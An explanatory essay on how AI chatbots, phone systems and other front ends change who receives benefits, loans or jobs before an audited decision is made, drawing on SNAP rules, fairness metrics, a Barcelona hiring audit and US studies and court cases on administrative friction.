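# How AI Systems Change Outcomes Before the Audited Decision

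## What is an audited decision, and what happens before it?

When a government agency, bank or employer uses software to help decide who gets a benefit, loan or job, an audit of that software usually looks at one step, the approval or refusal of the application. That step is the audited decision, the formal act that an audit, a law or an appeal process examines. The front end is everything a person deals with before that decision, such as the website, chatbot, phone line, form and interview booking. Organisations now use AI systems in the front end to answer questions, route calls and help with forms. Although these systems don't approve or refuse anyone, they can change who gets the benefit, loan or job, because some people never reach the decision and others reach it late or with a less complete application than they could have had.

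The effect is older than AI, and scholars of public administration have studied it for years in paper forms and office queues. US food assistance is a good example because federal rules specify nearly every step.

### From first question to payment

Denise, an invented applicant, is a home care aide with two children. She has just lost a third of her hours and qualifies for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. She is therefore part of the eligible population, which includes everyone who would qualify, whether or not they apply. Take-up is the share of those people who receive the benefit. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) compares SNAP's take-up, about two-thirds in an official estimate from 2007, with nearly 100% for Social Security and Medicare.

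Denise opens the state's website on her break and asks the chatbot whether people with jobs can get food stamps. The legal time limit for processing her application starts only when she files one. She can file with just a name, an address and a signature, according to *Office operations and application processing* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. She can do this on the day she makes contact, before any interview. If she calls or visits and shows interest, or mentions trouble affording food, the agency must encourage her to file that same day. This duty applies to contact "in person or by telephone", so it's unclear whether it covers a question typed to a chatbot.

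The filing date also affects how much money Denise receives, because benefits run from the date of application. If the chatbot leads her to think she should collect all her payslips first, and she files three weeks later, she loses three weeks of food money even if everything afterwards goes perfectly.

The next step is an interview with an eligibility worker. In Connecticut, which works under a federal waiver, staff call the applicant twice without an appointment. If nobody answers, they send a notice telling the household to call between 8 am and 4 pm on a weekday. Denise is with a client both times, and when she calls back, she waits in a queue until her break ends. This is an example of friction, the time, effort, confusion and delay a person must get through to reach a decision. Under the ordinary federal rule, the agency must tell her that she missed an interview and schedule a second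 one if she gets in touch within 30 days. It can't refuse her for missing the first interview until day 30. A refusal for missing a step, rather than for failing the eligibility rules, is called a procedural denial.

If she gets through, the agency checks her identity, address and income, and gives her at least 10 days to produce the documents. An eligibility worker then decides whether she qualifies and for how much. If she qualifies, the money goes onto her benefit card. The agency has 30 days from filing to get benefits to an eligible household, or 7 in urgent cases, according to *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP.

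The worker's determination is the audited decision. The eCFR's *Scope and purpose* describes SNAP's official audit, known as quality control. Reviewers sample households that receive benefits and check whether they are eligible and get the right amount. They also sample refusals, suspensions and terminations, and check whether each was correct. Under the eCFR's *Sampling*, a state with a large caseload ordinarily reviews at least 2,400 paid cases and 800 refusals, suspensions and terminations a year.

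This checking is serious, but it starts late. The sampling lists leave out households that withdrew before the determination, as well as anyone who gave up after asking a chatbot one question. The sample does include procedural denials, but for these the reviewer checks whether the agency was right to refuse under the rules. Refusing a household that would have qualified but missed its interview can therefore count as correct.

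Quality control can't measure the reach rate, the share of the eligible population whose case gets to the audited decision. The disparate impact ratio, a standard fairness check on approvals, has the same gap. It divides one group's success rate by that of the most successful group, and auditors commonly treat a result below 0.80 as a warning sign. If they compute it on applicants alone, it can stay above 0.80 even when hardly anyone in one group applies.

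### Three costs, in an office and in a chat window

The usual terms for the burdens people face on this path come from Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan. With Hope Harvey, they used an earlier definition of administrative burden, a person's experience of policy implementation as onerous, and divided it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the work of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and demands from officials. Psychological costs are stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's affairs. Herd and Moynihan were writing about citizens and the state, but people who apply for loans or jobs face the same three costs, so the term easily applies to any organisation.

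Burden in this sense can be justified. A programme for poor households, for example, has to find out who is poor. Moynihan and colleagues distinguish their concept from "red tape", a term scholars reserve for rules without a legitimate purpose. They also draw on behavioural economics to argue that burdens that look minor to the administrator who designs them can have large effects on the people who face them. People put off unpleasant tasks even when they would gain a lot in the long run, and too many options can lead them to choose nothing.

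In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had dealt with SNAP and had received at least one rejection, and let them try a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and a state policy manual. One participant's responses illustrate the trade-offs in both learning and compliance costs. For learning costs, the participant found the chatbot's explanation thorough and easy to follow, but would have called the office to ask whether it was safe to type in a case number. For compliance costs, the participant preferred the chatbot to an hour on hold, but would then have checked its answer on the website and by calling the SNAP office, which would bring back the phone call the chatbot had saved.

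Five of the ten participants accepted the answers without checking them, which saved effort but left them exposed if an answer was wrong. As for psychological costs, one participant liked being able to ask questions all day without bothering anyone, while another feared that an AI would be more likely to turn people down.

The study interviewed ten volunteers from a Reddit forum, nine of whom had a bachelor's or professional degree, so it can't show how common any of this is. Participants tried a prototype during the interview, so the study recorded their impressions and didn't measure whether any applications went better or worse. It is useful as a list of things that can happen.

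### Four ways to change a result without deciding anything

A front end that misinforms people can cost them benefits before there is any decision to audit. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 81-29c* (1981) reproduces a case that involved no computer, *Schweiker v. Hansen*. In June 1974 a woman spoke with a Social Security field representative for about 15 minutes and asked whether she could get "mother's insurance benefits". He wrongly told her that she could not, and she left without filing. Nearly a year later she learned the truth, applied and began to receive payments, with the 12 months of back pay that the law allowed. She then asked for the back pay she would have received if she had filed on the day of the conversation, and the Supreme Court refused. The wrong answer had cost her months of benefits, even though no official had ever denied her a claim. A chatbot can cause the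 same loss, and it can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the question.

The second channel is routing, or whether a person gets to the form, office or human who can act. Code for America, a nonprofit that works on government technology, helped New York with the virtual assistant for WIC, a nutrition programme for women, infants and children. Its *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* reports that nearly half of the people who used the assistant mistakenly thought they were starting an application. Some presumably found the real form afterwards, but Code for America doesn't report how many never did. Operators of such systems often track the containment rate, the share of contacts that end in the automated system without passing to a human. A high rate could mean that the assistant settled most questions or that people gave up, and operators can't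 tell which from the rate alone.

The most familiar way a front end affects outcomes is by changing how much effort it takes to apply. It can add work by asking for a document twice or putting the only working phone number behind six menus, or it can remove steps. Maryland's chatbot for Summer EBT, a grocery benefit for families with children, helped families find out whether they needed to apply, since some already qualified through a streamlined process and didn't have to fill out a form.

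The least visible channel shapes what the later decision-maker sees. One of the participants interviewed by Jo and colleagues had no lease to prove his housing costs, and a helpful caseworker suggested another form of proof. Denise, who rents a room from a cousin, could be in the same position. If the chatbot mentions other kinds of proof, her housing costs go into the file. If it asks only for a lease, she may leave the line blank. An eligibility worker could then decide correctly on either file and arrive at different benefit amounts. SNAP has a partial safeguard, because the interviewer must explore unclear or incomplete information with the household and may not simply read the form back, but this helps only if the interviewer can tell that something is missing.

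AI tools can help or hinder people through all four channels, and the people who build them often intend to help. In *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, Webb, of the UK government's AI Studio, uses the three costs to prompt design ideas, asking what an agent would look like if it tackled the problem of people not knowing a service exists. These are still ideas, and their effect on take-up has not yet been measured. But a good assistant could bring someone like Denise, who has ten free minutes and a phone, to a decision she would otherwise never reach.

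### Why a conversation usually isn't a decision

Organisations have reasons for placing their decision points where they do. A formal decision has legal effect, leaves a record and carries a right of appeal, and each of these takes staff and money.

SNAP rules sharply separate steps with legal effect from the help applicants get beforehand. Under the eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements*, only state employees hired through a merit system may interview and certify applicants, with a few exceptions. The same rule encourages states to use volunteers for outreach, prescreening and help with applications. USDA's guidance on staff from outside the merit system likewise treats answering applicants' common questions as a low-risk function that needs no federal approval. A USDA memo on automation (2025) does count changes in how applicants interact with the agency among the "major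 changes" that states must report, but reporting a new chatbot is not the same as auditing what it tells people.

In practice, appeal rights have a similar limit. The hearing rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) is broadly worded, and a household has 90 days to request a hearing about any agency action that affects its participation. A misleading answer might conceivably qualify. But the agency gives written notice of this right when someone applies, so a person who was discouraged from applying by the answer never gets the notice and may not find out within 90 days that anything went wrong.

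There is a decent argument for leaving conversations informal. In *Hansen* the Court pointed to the thousands of employees who used the agency's handbook and the "untold numbers" of oral inquiries each year. If every mistake in those conversations could bind the government, the written filing requirement would mean little, and an agency might tell its staff to answer fewer questions, which would hurt the people who most need to ask.

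Social Security later adopted a compromise. Its *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation* allows an earlier filing date for a person who didn't apply because an employee gave them wrong information. The claimant's word alone isn't enough. The agency prefers written evidence, such as its own record of the call, and the misinformation must have come from "one of our employees", a phrase that doesn't clearly cover a chatbot. However, a chatbot could leave better evidence than the field representative did in 1974, because software can keep a transcript of every exchange, provided that the organisation chooses to store it and lets the person have a copy.

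### Deterrence, carelessness and effects nobody noticed

Steering is a systematic effect of a front end on who gets what, intended or not. The word covers three situations that need different evidence and remedies.

Officials sometimes make a process harder so that fewer people get through it. Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, describe a 1940 memo by Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary of state, on how to obstruct visas while refugees were trying to leave Europe. The memo proves that the burden was deliberate policy, but such documents are rare. Herd and Moynihan also suggest inferring a hidden aim where a burden has no tangible connection with its stated purpose. That seems reasonable for a law that legislators debated line by line, but riskier for software, where a pointless step may remain because nobody got round to deleting it.

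Careless design has no such aim. The Obama administration wanted people to enrol in health insurance, but the launch of the federal website for buying it was a disaster, which Herd and Moynihan attribute to weak administrative capacity. Problems like this usually show up in complaints or abandoned forms, and the people in charge can fairly be criticised for not testing the service or not acting on what they saw.

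The hardest case is an effect that nobody noticed and that ordinary testing might well miss. Suppose the chatbot gives everyone accurate answers but adds a link to the application only when a question contains the word "apply". Denise asked whether people with jobs "can get" food stamps, so she sees no link. Nobody chose this, and each answer looks fine on its own, so a reviewer has to compare answers across people to find the pattern. One method is a matched-pair test, in which a tester makes two requests to the same service that differ in a single trait, here the wording, and compares how they are treated. Another is to keep a randomly chosen hold-out group on the old service, so that the agency can measure what the new one changed.

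## How can outcomes be unequal when the audited decision is fair?

Whether Denise gets food assistance depends on whether her case reaches an eligibility worker and on what the worker then decides. For a group of eligible people, the two rates multiply:

share of eligible people who benefit = reach rate × approval rate among those who reach the decision

This holds by definition, as long as both rates count only eligible people. Published approval rates usually include applicants who don't qualify, so an auditor must first exclude them. An audit of the decision measures only the approval rate.

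Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 eligible people, but only 800 people in A and 500 in B reach the decision. Workers approve 90% of those who reach it in each group, so 720 people in A and 450 in B receive the benefit. The disparate impact ratio for approvals is 1.0 because the approval rates are equal. The end-to-end ratio, which compares the share of all eligible people who receive the benefit, is 45% divided by 72%, or 0.625. This is below the usual warning line of 0.80.

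The workers couldn't fix this disparity by approving more people from group B. Approving all 500 would raise the end-to-end ratio only to 0.69, and reaching 0.80 would take 576 approvals. The cause acts before the decision, but it isn't necessarily the front end, since people in group B may need the benefit less or may not want it.

Unemployment insurance offers a rough real-world parallel. According to *Racial Inequality in Unemployment Insurance Receipt and Take-Up*, Black people who leave or lose a job are 24% less likely than white people to receive benefits. Differences in eligibility explain little of this gap. Most of it comes from lower take-up among people who probably qualified, and about half of the take-up gap is associated with Black workers earning less and being more likely to live in the South. The take-up measure doesn't separate people who never applied from people whom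 the state turned down, so the 24% gap doesn't only reflect differences in who applies.

*Disparities in Access to Unemployment Insurance During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2023) measures filing and payment separately. In California in early December 2019, new claims amounted to about 23% of job separations, and about 85% of new claims led to a payment. Most of the drop therefore came before any official looked at a claim, although many people who leave a job don't qualify and are right not to file. Multiplying the two rates gives 19%, fairly close to the 23% of unemployed Californians who were collecting benefits, but the match is partly luck. A year later the product was 13% while 97% were collecting, because the 97% counts everyone on the rolls in a given week, including people who had applied months before. Multiplying the rates gives the share of people who receive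 benefits only when both rates cover the same people.

The decision itself can also be unequal. *Racial Inequality in the U.S. Unemployment Insurance System* (Skandalis, Marinescu and Massenkoff, 2023) found an 18.3% gap between Black and white claimants in the benefits to which they were entitled. Differences between state rules alone produced an 8.4% gap after adjustment for work history. Measuring reach can therefore supplement the usual audit but can't replace it.

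### A service can get worse while its approval rate improves

Suppose a single group has 1,000 applicants. 600 have simple cases, such as one employer and a full set of payslips, and workers approve 95% of them. The other 400 have complex cases, such as irregular hours or a room rented from a cousin, and workers approve 60%. The agency then installs a phone system that can't handle unusual questions, and half the people with complex cases give up. The last row of the table shows the opposite change, where a better front end brings in 200 more complex cases.

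| | Simple cases | Complex cases | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 | 400 | 810 | 190 | 81% |
| Half the complex cases give up | 600 | 200 | 690 | 110 | 86% |
| 200 more complex cases arrive | 600 | 600 | 930 | 270 | 77.5% |

After the new phone system is introduced, 120 fewer people receive the benefit, but nearly every measure on a manager's dashboard improves. The approval rate rises by five points and refusals fall by 42%. Staff have a fifth fewer cases, and most of the remaining cases are easy, so processing times and appeals would probably fall as well. Staff are no better at making decisions than before. The approval rate rises because cases that were less likely to be approved no longer reach them.

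The better front end adds 120 recipients, but the approval rate drops and refusals rise, so a manager who judged it by those two measures might switch it off.

A rising approval rate can also be good news. If a chatbot had correctly told 160 people whom workers would have refused that they didn't qualify, the approval rate would have risen to 96% without anyone losing a benefit, and those people would have been saved an afternoon of paperwork. Distinguishing this case from the harmful one requires looking at the number of recipients, not just the approval rate. That works at least if the number of people in need stays roughly constant, which it won't in a recession.

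When people drop out before the decision, their absence can also hide unequal standards in the decision itself. Suppose group A reaches the decision with 600 simple and 400 complex cases, while the front end has cut group B to 600 simple and 200 complex. Workers who applied the same standard to both groups would approve 81% of A and 86% of B. If they instead approve 81% of each, the ratio of approval rates is 1.0 and the audit finds no disparity, but B gets 42 fewer approvals than it would have under A's standard.

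*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) identifies this problem in research on police use of force. Police records cover the people officers stopped but not those they saw and let go. If officers need stronger grounds to stop a white person than a Black or Hispanic person, the white people in the records will pose more of a threat on average, so equal use of force against the groups can conceal bias. In New York's data, an analysis that ignored biased stops would class 10% of the uses of force against Black and Hispanic people as discriminatory, while Knox and colleagues' corrected estimate was 39%. The correction depends on an assumption about how many stops were biased, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions are hard to verify. *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reports that a coding error had introduced the wrong value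 for the amount of bias in stops into the estimates for Black civilians, and that correcting it changed the numbers slightly but not the conclusions.

Other statisticians think the problem is less severe. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, describe a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people after reading the arresting officer's report. Even if the arrests were biased, researchers can estimate whether the prosecutor treats arrested people differently by race, as long as they can compare similar cases from each group and those cases don't differ in some other way that affects the prosecutor's decision. The method fails if, for example, the prosecutor reads witness statements that the researchers never see, and white suspects' files contain more of them.

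SNAP resembles the prosecutor's case more than the police one because applicants first deal with a chatbot or phone line, and an eligibility worker later reads a file. An auditor who has the files can compare applicants with similar files and reach a sound finding about how workers treat the applicants who reach them, although the interview may contain information that never enters the file. Approval rates alone can't safely support even that finding.

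### When nobody knows how many people are eligible

In the first example, each group had exactly 1,000 eligible people. Real agencies know how many people applied but can only estimate how many were eligible.

Suppose group A still has 720 recipients out of 1,000 eligible people and group B still has 450 recipients, but the best surveys put B's eligible population between 600 and 1,000. Then between 45% and 75% of B's eligible people benefit, and the end-to-end ratio is between 0.625 and 1.04.

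These bounds range from a severe shortfall for group B to a slight advantage, so an auditor can neither conclude that group B is worse off nor clear the service. Reporting the midpoint, 0.83, as a best guess would be a mistake, because nothing in the data makes the middle of the range more likely than the ends.

The auditor can still work out how the result depends on the size of B's eligible population. The two groups do equally well if B has 625 eligible people, and the ratio falls below 0.80 if B has more than 781. If a better survey or linked tax records raised the lower limit from 600 to 800, the range would shrink to between 0.625 and 0.78. The auditor could then report a ratio below the warning line without knowing the exact population. Uncertainty about group A widens the range. If A's eligible population is anywhere from 900 to 1,100, the original range becomes 0.56 to 1.15.

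*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) uses bounds of this kind when each person's group is unknown. In a lending example, guessing group membership from location and income left a wide range of possible disparities. A single figure would have required an assumption that the data didn't support. Sometimes researchers can estimate the missing information from differences among the gatekeepers. *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* (Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst, 2025) uses differences in how intensively officers enforce the law to estimate the racial makeup of the people at risk of arrest.

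### Fair steps can make an unfair process

So far the front end has been a single step, but Denise has to get past a chatbot, a form, an interview and a request for documents. Small disadvantages at each step multiply. If group B gets through each of two successive steps at 0.85 times group A's rate, each step passes the 0.80 test, but the combined ratio is about 0.72, which fails it.

In *Fair Pipelines* (2017), Bower, Strauss and colleagues worked out when this multiplication is valid. They call a sequence of decisions a pipeline, and for each step they divide the pass rate of qualified people from a minority group by the pass rate of qualified people from the majority. The overall ratio is the product of the steps' ratios if nobody can succeed at the end without passing the first step, and if "qualified" at every step means qualified for the final outcome.

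The condition about "qualified" often fails because the first step usually tests for something else. Bower and colleagues describe a job candidate who has the skills but a poor résumé, because nobody showed them how to write one. A recruiter who treats equally good résumés equally is fair by the résumé test but may still screen out skilled people from one group. The chatbot that links to the application only for people who type "apply" is fair in the same narrow sense.

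A later step can undo an earlier correction. In Bower and colleagues' example, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and then two jobs. If each minority applicant is three times as likely to get an interview, the expected interview list has 15 majority and 5 minority candidates, and even-handed hiring then gives the minority half a job on average. If the people who hire favour the majority threefold, the minority's expected share falls to a fifth of a job, the same as with no correction. Hiring can also correct an unfair interview stage only up to a limit, because employers can't hire people who never got an interview.

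Competition can also make outcomes unequal when each decision is fair. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a company that picks teams and later promotes the best performer on each. With good intentions, it gives every minority employee a mentor on the team. The mentors outperform them, so the minority employees rarely win promotion, although selection was fair and each promotion went to the strongest member. The paper proves that unfairness from such combinations can be arbitrarily large even with two steps, and that checking each step separately won't reveal it. This problem matters more for jobs, where candidates compete, than for SNAP, which pays everyone who qualifies.

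They also ask whether fairness should hold among the people who got through or among everyone, and either choice alone can mislead. Suppose two similar candidates each have a 10% chance of joining a company, after which one has a 90% chance of promotion and the other 10%. Before either joins, their chances of being promoted there are 9% and 1%. The gap is then eight percentage points instead of 80, because both are unlikely to get in, but one candidate is still nine times as likely to be promoted as the other. An auditor would do well to report both ratios and gaps, for those who reached the decision and for everyone who could have.

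Some newer research measures hiring stage by stage. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulates a company in which AI agents act first as a screening committee and then as executives, and it measures the gap between groups separately at each stage. The metrics in *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) start with each group's share of the candidate pool. That share is hard to interpret on its own, because a pool that is 10% group B might be representative or might be missing most of B. Findings about one step don't carry over to the rest. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 30,384 AI evaluations of paired résumés that found almost no effect of gender or race under clean conditions. It contrasts this study with an audit of a whole hiring process in Barcelona, and warns that no such study is a "portable fairness certificate".

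### Barcelona's public employment agency

That audit, reported in *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), covers about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy, so one person can appear many times. The agency, Barcelona Activa, belongs to the city council and finds candidates for employers by searching a database of job seekers on TalentClue, a commercial platform. This search acts as a front end, even though no one talks to a chatbot, because employers never consider candidates the search leaves out.

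Galdón-Clavell divides the process into seven stages. The agency receives a vacancy and assigns it to an analyst, who turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords and runs the search. TalentClue returns a list of profiles, the analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer interviews and hires. The available filters include sex and age. The agency doesn't record which filters or keywords an analyst used, or who the search left out.

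Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Women's rate of hires per registration was about 0.93 times men's. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to such totals, like the audits New York City requires for hiring tools, would have found the system fair. Yet for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted women in 7.43% of cases and men in 9.45%, a ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs. Women did about as well as men in part-time jobs and in the lowest pay band.

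Here an earlier step looks unfair even though the total looks fair. Since analysts shortlisted men at a higher rate overall, near-equality in hiring means either that employers hired shortlisted women more readily than shortlisted men or that the hiring records are incomplete. The records may be incomplete, since Galdón-Clavell writes that the data don't capture employers' decisions after the shortlist. That leaves it unclear what "hired" means in them.

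Other figures also fit together badly:

- 24% of records reportedly lack gender, which would leave about 378,000, yet the audit gives more than 240,000 each for men and women.
- Men's overall shortlisting rate, 11.89%, is higher than their rate in any of the three pay bands. An average can't exceed all its parts, so the bands probably omit many records, and the 0.786 may describe only some of the jobs.
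- The audit reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of non-EU candidates to employers and gives the size of that group as 242. One person out of 242 would already be 0.4%.

There may be simple explanations, such as different subsets of the data, but the audit doesn't give any. Its significance tests also treat records as independent, although one person can have many, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The problem is worst for non-binary candidates, whom analysts shortlisted at less than a third of the rate for men. That estimate is based on 285 records, which could belong to far fewer people, and Galdón-Clavell rightly calls it indicative.

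The gaps between men and women in shortlisting are probably too large to be due to chance, but the audit can't identify the cause because it has no data on skills or experience. Analysts shortlisted people with higher education about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were entry-level. Women held more of the higher qualifications, so part of the gender gap may come from how the agency treats overqualified candidates. The gap also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates halved over the same years, which would shrink the gap in percentage points even if the ratio between women's and men's rates stayed the same. But a rough calculation from the overall rates suggests that women's rate rose from about 0.7 of men's to nearly 0.9. A five-year average may therefore describe the early years better than the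 last year.

Galdón-Clavell heads Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, and the study uses the firm's own method. It recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluation providers, a service that a firm like Eticas could sell. That interest is a reason for caution about the broader claim that hidden gaps of this kind are "the rule, not the exception", which one agency's records can't establish. It doesn't make the figures wrong, and the audit discloses many of its limits.

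People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the records contain no one in that age group. At the same share, they would have accounted for about 77,000 entries. If the records are complete, this is the most extreme form of the first example, because a group with no cases has no approval rate, so a check on approvals can't compare it with other groups.

The audit offers three explanations. Older people may not have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data before the analysis. The complete absence of older candidates over five years suggests the third, because biased searches would normally leave at least a few. The agency had contact with people near this age. Barcelona Activa's *We bring two editions of Mentoring+ to a close* (2022) describes a programme for unemployed people aged 50 and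 over that had 378 participants that year. In the wider province, 20% of participants in one set of local employment activities in 2019 were 55 or older, according to Diputació de Barcelona's *Recull d'activitats per als serveis locals d'ocupació*. But people in these programmes may not have been in the job-matching database, so these figures don't show which explanation is right.

Galdón-Clavell anticipates this objection and argues that missing data would itself be a finding about whether anyone can audit the system. That is fair, but the audit's summary instead treats the absence of people over 55 as evidence of exclusion by age. Barcelona Activa could find out which explanation is right by counting the people over 55 in its original registration database.

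## How much does friction change who receives a benefit?

Barcelona's records show whom analysts shortlisted but not why. To isolate the effect of friction, researchers need to compare people who face different amounts of it for reasons unrelated to their needs or eligibility. Several US studies of benefit programmes come close to this. In one of the strongest, moving an interview from the start of a month to the end lowered the share of households that kept their food assistance by more than ten percentage points. Most of the households that lost it regained it within weeks, but about a quarter went without it for at least a year.

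### The date on an appointment letter

People on SNAP must periodically show that they still qualify, a step called recertification. In San Francisco, most households did this once a year, and it included an interview with a caseworker, usually by phone. The deadline was the last day of the month, whatever the date of the interview. Homonoff and Somerville (2020), in *Program Recertification Costs*, used how the county set interview dates. Caseworkers sorted households by case number and assigned them to the available days in rotation. With 20 days, cases 1, 21 and 41 got the first day, and cases 2, 22 and 42 got the second. Whether a family's interview fell on the 2nd or the 28th was therefore close to random.

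Across 39,360 recertifications between November 2014 and November 2016, each day's delay in the interview date lowered a household's chance of recertifying by 0.38 percentage points. A household with the last interview date of the month was 10.6 points less likely to recertify than one with the first, a fall of 22% relative to the average success rate of 48%. The date wouldn't matter if only ineligible households failed to recertify, so some of those that failed were eligible.

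Households with the last interview date were 7 percentage points less likely to complete any interview before the deadline. Later dates didn't make households more likely to miss the first appointment, but those who missed it had less time to arrange another. Only 6% of households rescheduled in advance, and Homonoff and Somerville suspect that many had forgotten the interview or never knew about it. The effect of a later date was more than twice as large for phone interviews as for in-person interviews, and it was smaller for households that had signed up for text messages. Neither the interview format nor text message enrollment was randomly assigned, so these differences are only suggestive evidence about the cause.

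Households that fail to recertify often return to SNAP. Those with the last interview date were about 2.3 percentage points less likely than those with the first to receive SNAP at any time in the following year, much smaller than the 10.6-point gap in recertification. On average, a household that failed because of a late interview lost $558 over the year (95% confidence interval $169 to $948). That average combines households that missed about a week of benefits, perhaps $35, with others that lost a whole year, worth up to $2,300 for a person living alone. Leaving and quickly returning, which researchers call "churn", is common elsewhere too. *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025) cites a USDA study in which 17% to 28% of SNAP households in selected states left and came back within four months.

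The San Francisco estimate is unusually clean, but it covers only people who already had SNAP. They knew about the programme and had accepted whatever stigma they felt, so the study mostly measures the effect of a compliance cost. Someone like Denise, who is still finding out whether she can apply, also faces learning costs and might react more or less strongly. The county also sent the paperwork for early interviews two or three days sooner, which accounts for a small part of the effect.

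### Easier interviews and simpler letters

In one of two experiments meant to make the interview easier to complete, Giannella and colleagues let SNAP applicants in Los Angeles phone in on their own schedule. Approvals within 30 days rose by 6 percentage points and approvals within five days nearly doubled, according to *What Actually Happens When You Apply for Benefits* (2026), a guide for applicants by the company Benefit Bull. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) reports increases of 6% in approvals and 2% in long-term participation, probably meaning percentage points. Either way, the lasting gain was about a third of the initial one. That fits what happened in San Francisco, where most of the households that lost benefits over a late interview soon got them back.

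In Boulder County, Colorado, Kim and colleagues compared text reminders about flexible interviews with mailed reminders. According to Daw and colleagues' summary, people who got the texts completed their interviews earlier and were 10% more likely to complete them. Not everyone who completes an interview is approved, so the effect on who receives benefits could be smaller. Still, the texts did better than mailed reminders, which is a harder comparison than no reminder.

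The wording of a notice can also affect who receives a benefit. Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli (2015) ran a mailing experiment with the US tax authority on the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supplements low wages. Homonoff and Somerville cite it as evidence that telling people about a benefit they probably qualify for raises enrolment, and that simpler notices raised take-up among the very poor. Of these studies, it is the closest to what a chatbot does, because it changed what people read about the credit, not the credit itself. It suggests that a clear explanation can bring in people who would otherwise miss out, though it offers little evidence about explanations that are clear but wrong.

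### When Indiana automated its caseworkers' help

Indiana changed far more at once. In 2006 it gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to automate the help caseworkers gave people on its welfare programmes. People could apply and recertify remotely, and the state expected lower costs and more convenience. The state began introducing the system county by county in late 2007 and ended it two years later, when it covered 59 of 92 counties.

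Wu and Meyer used the rollout as a natural experiment, with records on nearly 3 million recipients. According to a research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, they estimated that one year after the rollout, enrolment had fallen by 15% in SNAP, 24% in TANF (cash assistance for families with children) and 4% in Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). The likely causes were too little personal help, less tolerance for mistakes on forms, and delays and technical faults at overwhelmed call centres.

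The number of people joining fell by a similar amount in all three programmes, but the number leaving rose most in TANF, where families had to recertify more often and had fewer places to turn for help. The rise in Medicaid was too small to distinguish from chance. A bad front end therefore seems to do more damage when people have to go through it more often. The damage can also last, since the effects on SNAP and Medicaid enrolment continued after the state dropped the system.

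These falls in enrolment don't measure take-up, because some of the people who left may no longer have qualified. Indiana also changed the forms, the phone lines and the role of caseworkers at the same time, so the totals don't show how much each change contributed. Any one of them could matter by itself. Homonoff and Somerville cite studies in which closing local offices was enough to reduce applications.

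### Missouri's interview line

Missouri offered SNAP applicants the flexibility that had helped applicants in Los Angeles. Under a federal waiver, the state didn't have to schedule interviews. It sent applicants a letter telling them to call within five days. They could choose when to call, but often nobody answered.

Three people who needed SNAP and a nonprofit called Empower Missouri sued over the phone system at Missouri's Department of Social Services. The US District Court for the Western District of Missouri described the system in *Holmes v. Knodell*, decided in May 2024. The software could hold any number of callers, but the department capped the queue. Once the queue passed the cap, the software estimated each new caller's wait and added a margin, which was two hours as of May 2023. If the total ran past closing time, the software played a message and ended the call. Someone who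 called at 2.05 pm and faced a two-hour wait would have lost the call, even though the estimated answer time was 4.05 and the centre was open until 6.

In the first half of 2023 the centre routinely began turning callers away by 2 pm. In July it turned away 64,053 calls to the interview queue, and average waits exceeded 50 minutes. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the queue.

The other routes to an interview had gaps of their own:

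- Callers could book an appointment by phone only once they were in the queue, so the people whom the system turned away never heard the option.
- The whole state had 15 phone appointments an hour, which SNAP applicants shared with people who had other business, and the booking system ignored everyone's deadlines.
- An automatic dialler phoned most applicants once. If they answered but pressed 2 because they had no time to talk, it never called them again.

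On day 30 the eligibility system refused everyone who hadn't had an interview, however often they had tried.

Mary Holmes has throat cancer and lung disease, and she has no internet access. In January 2022 she paid a relative to drive her to an office, where staff took her application but wouldn't interview her. She then phoned repeatedly. On one call she heard that 692 people were ahead of her, and she waited an hour and 37 minutes without reaching anyone. The state denied her application in February. She got her benefits in March 2023, after suing.

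### The ruling and the appeal

The district court found that Missouri had broken federal SNAP law, disability law and the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires the state to use fair procedures before depriving someone of property. The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that people have a property interest in benefits the law entitles them to, and appeals courts have extended this to applicants.

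The judge used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide which procedures were fair. It weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong result and the value of better procedures, and the government's interests. The applicants stood to lose food, and the risk of error was high because the state had refused people whose eligibility it didn't dispute without giving them a realistic chance of an interview. The judge also doubted that Missouri lacked the money to do better, since the federal government pays for all SNAP benefits and at least half the cost of running the programme. Refusing everyone on day 30, regardless of their attempts to get an interview, was therefore arbitrary. Each refusal was still correct on paper, because the applicant had missed the interview.

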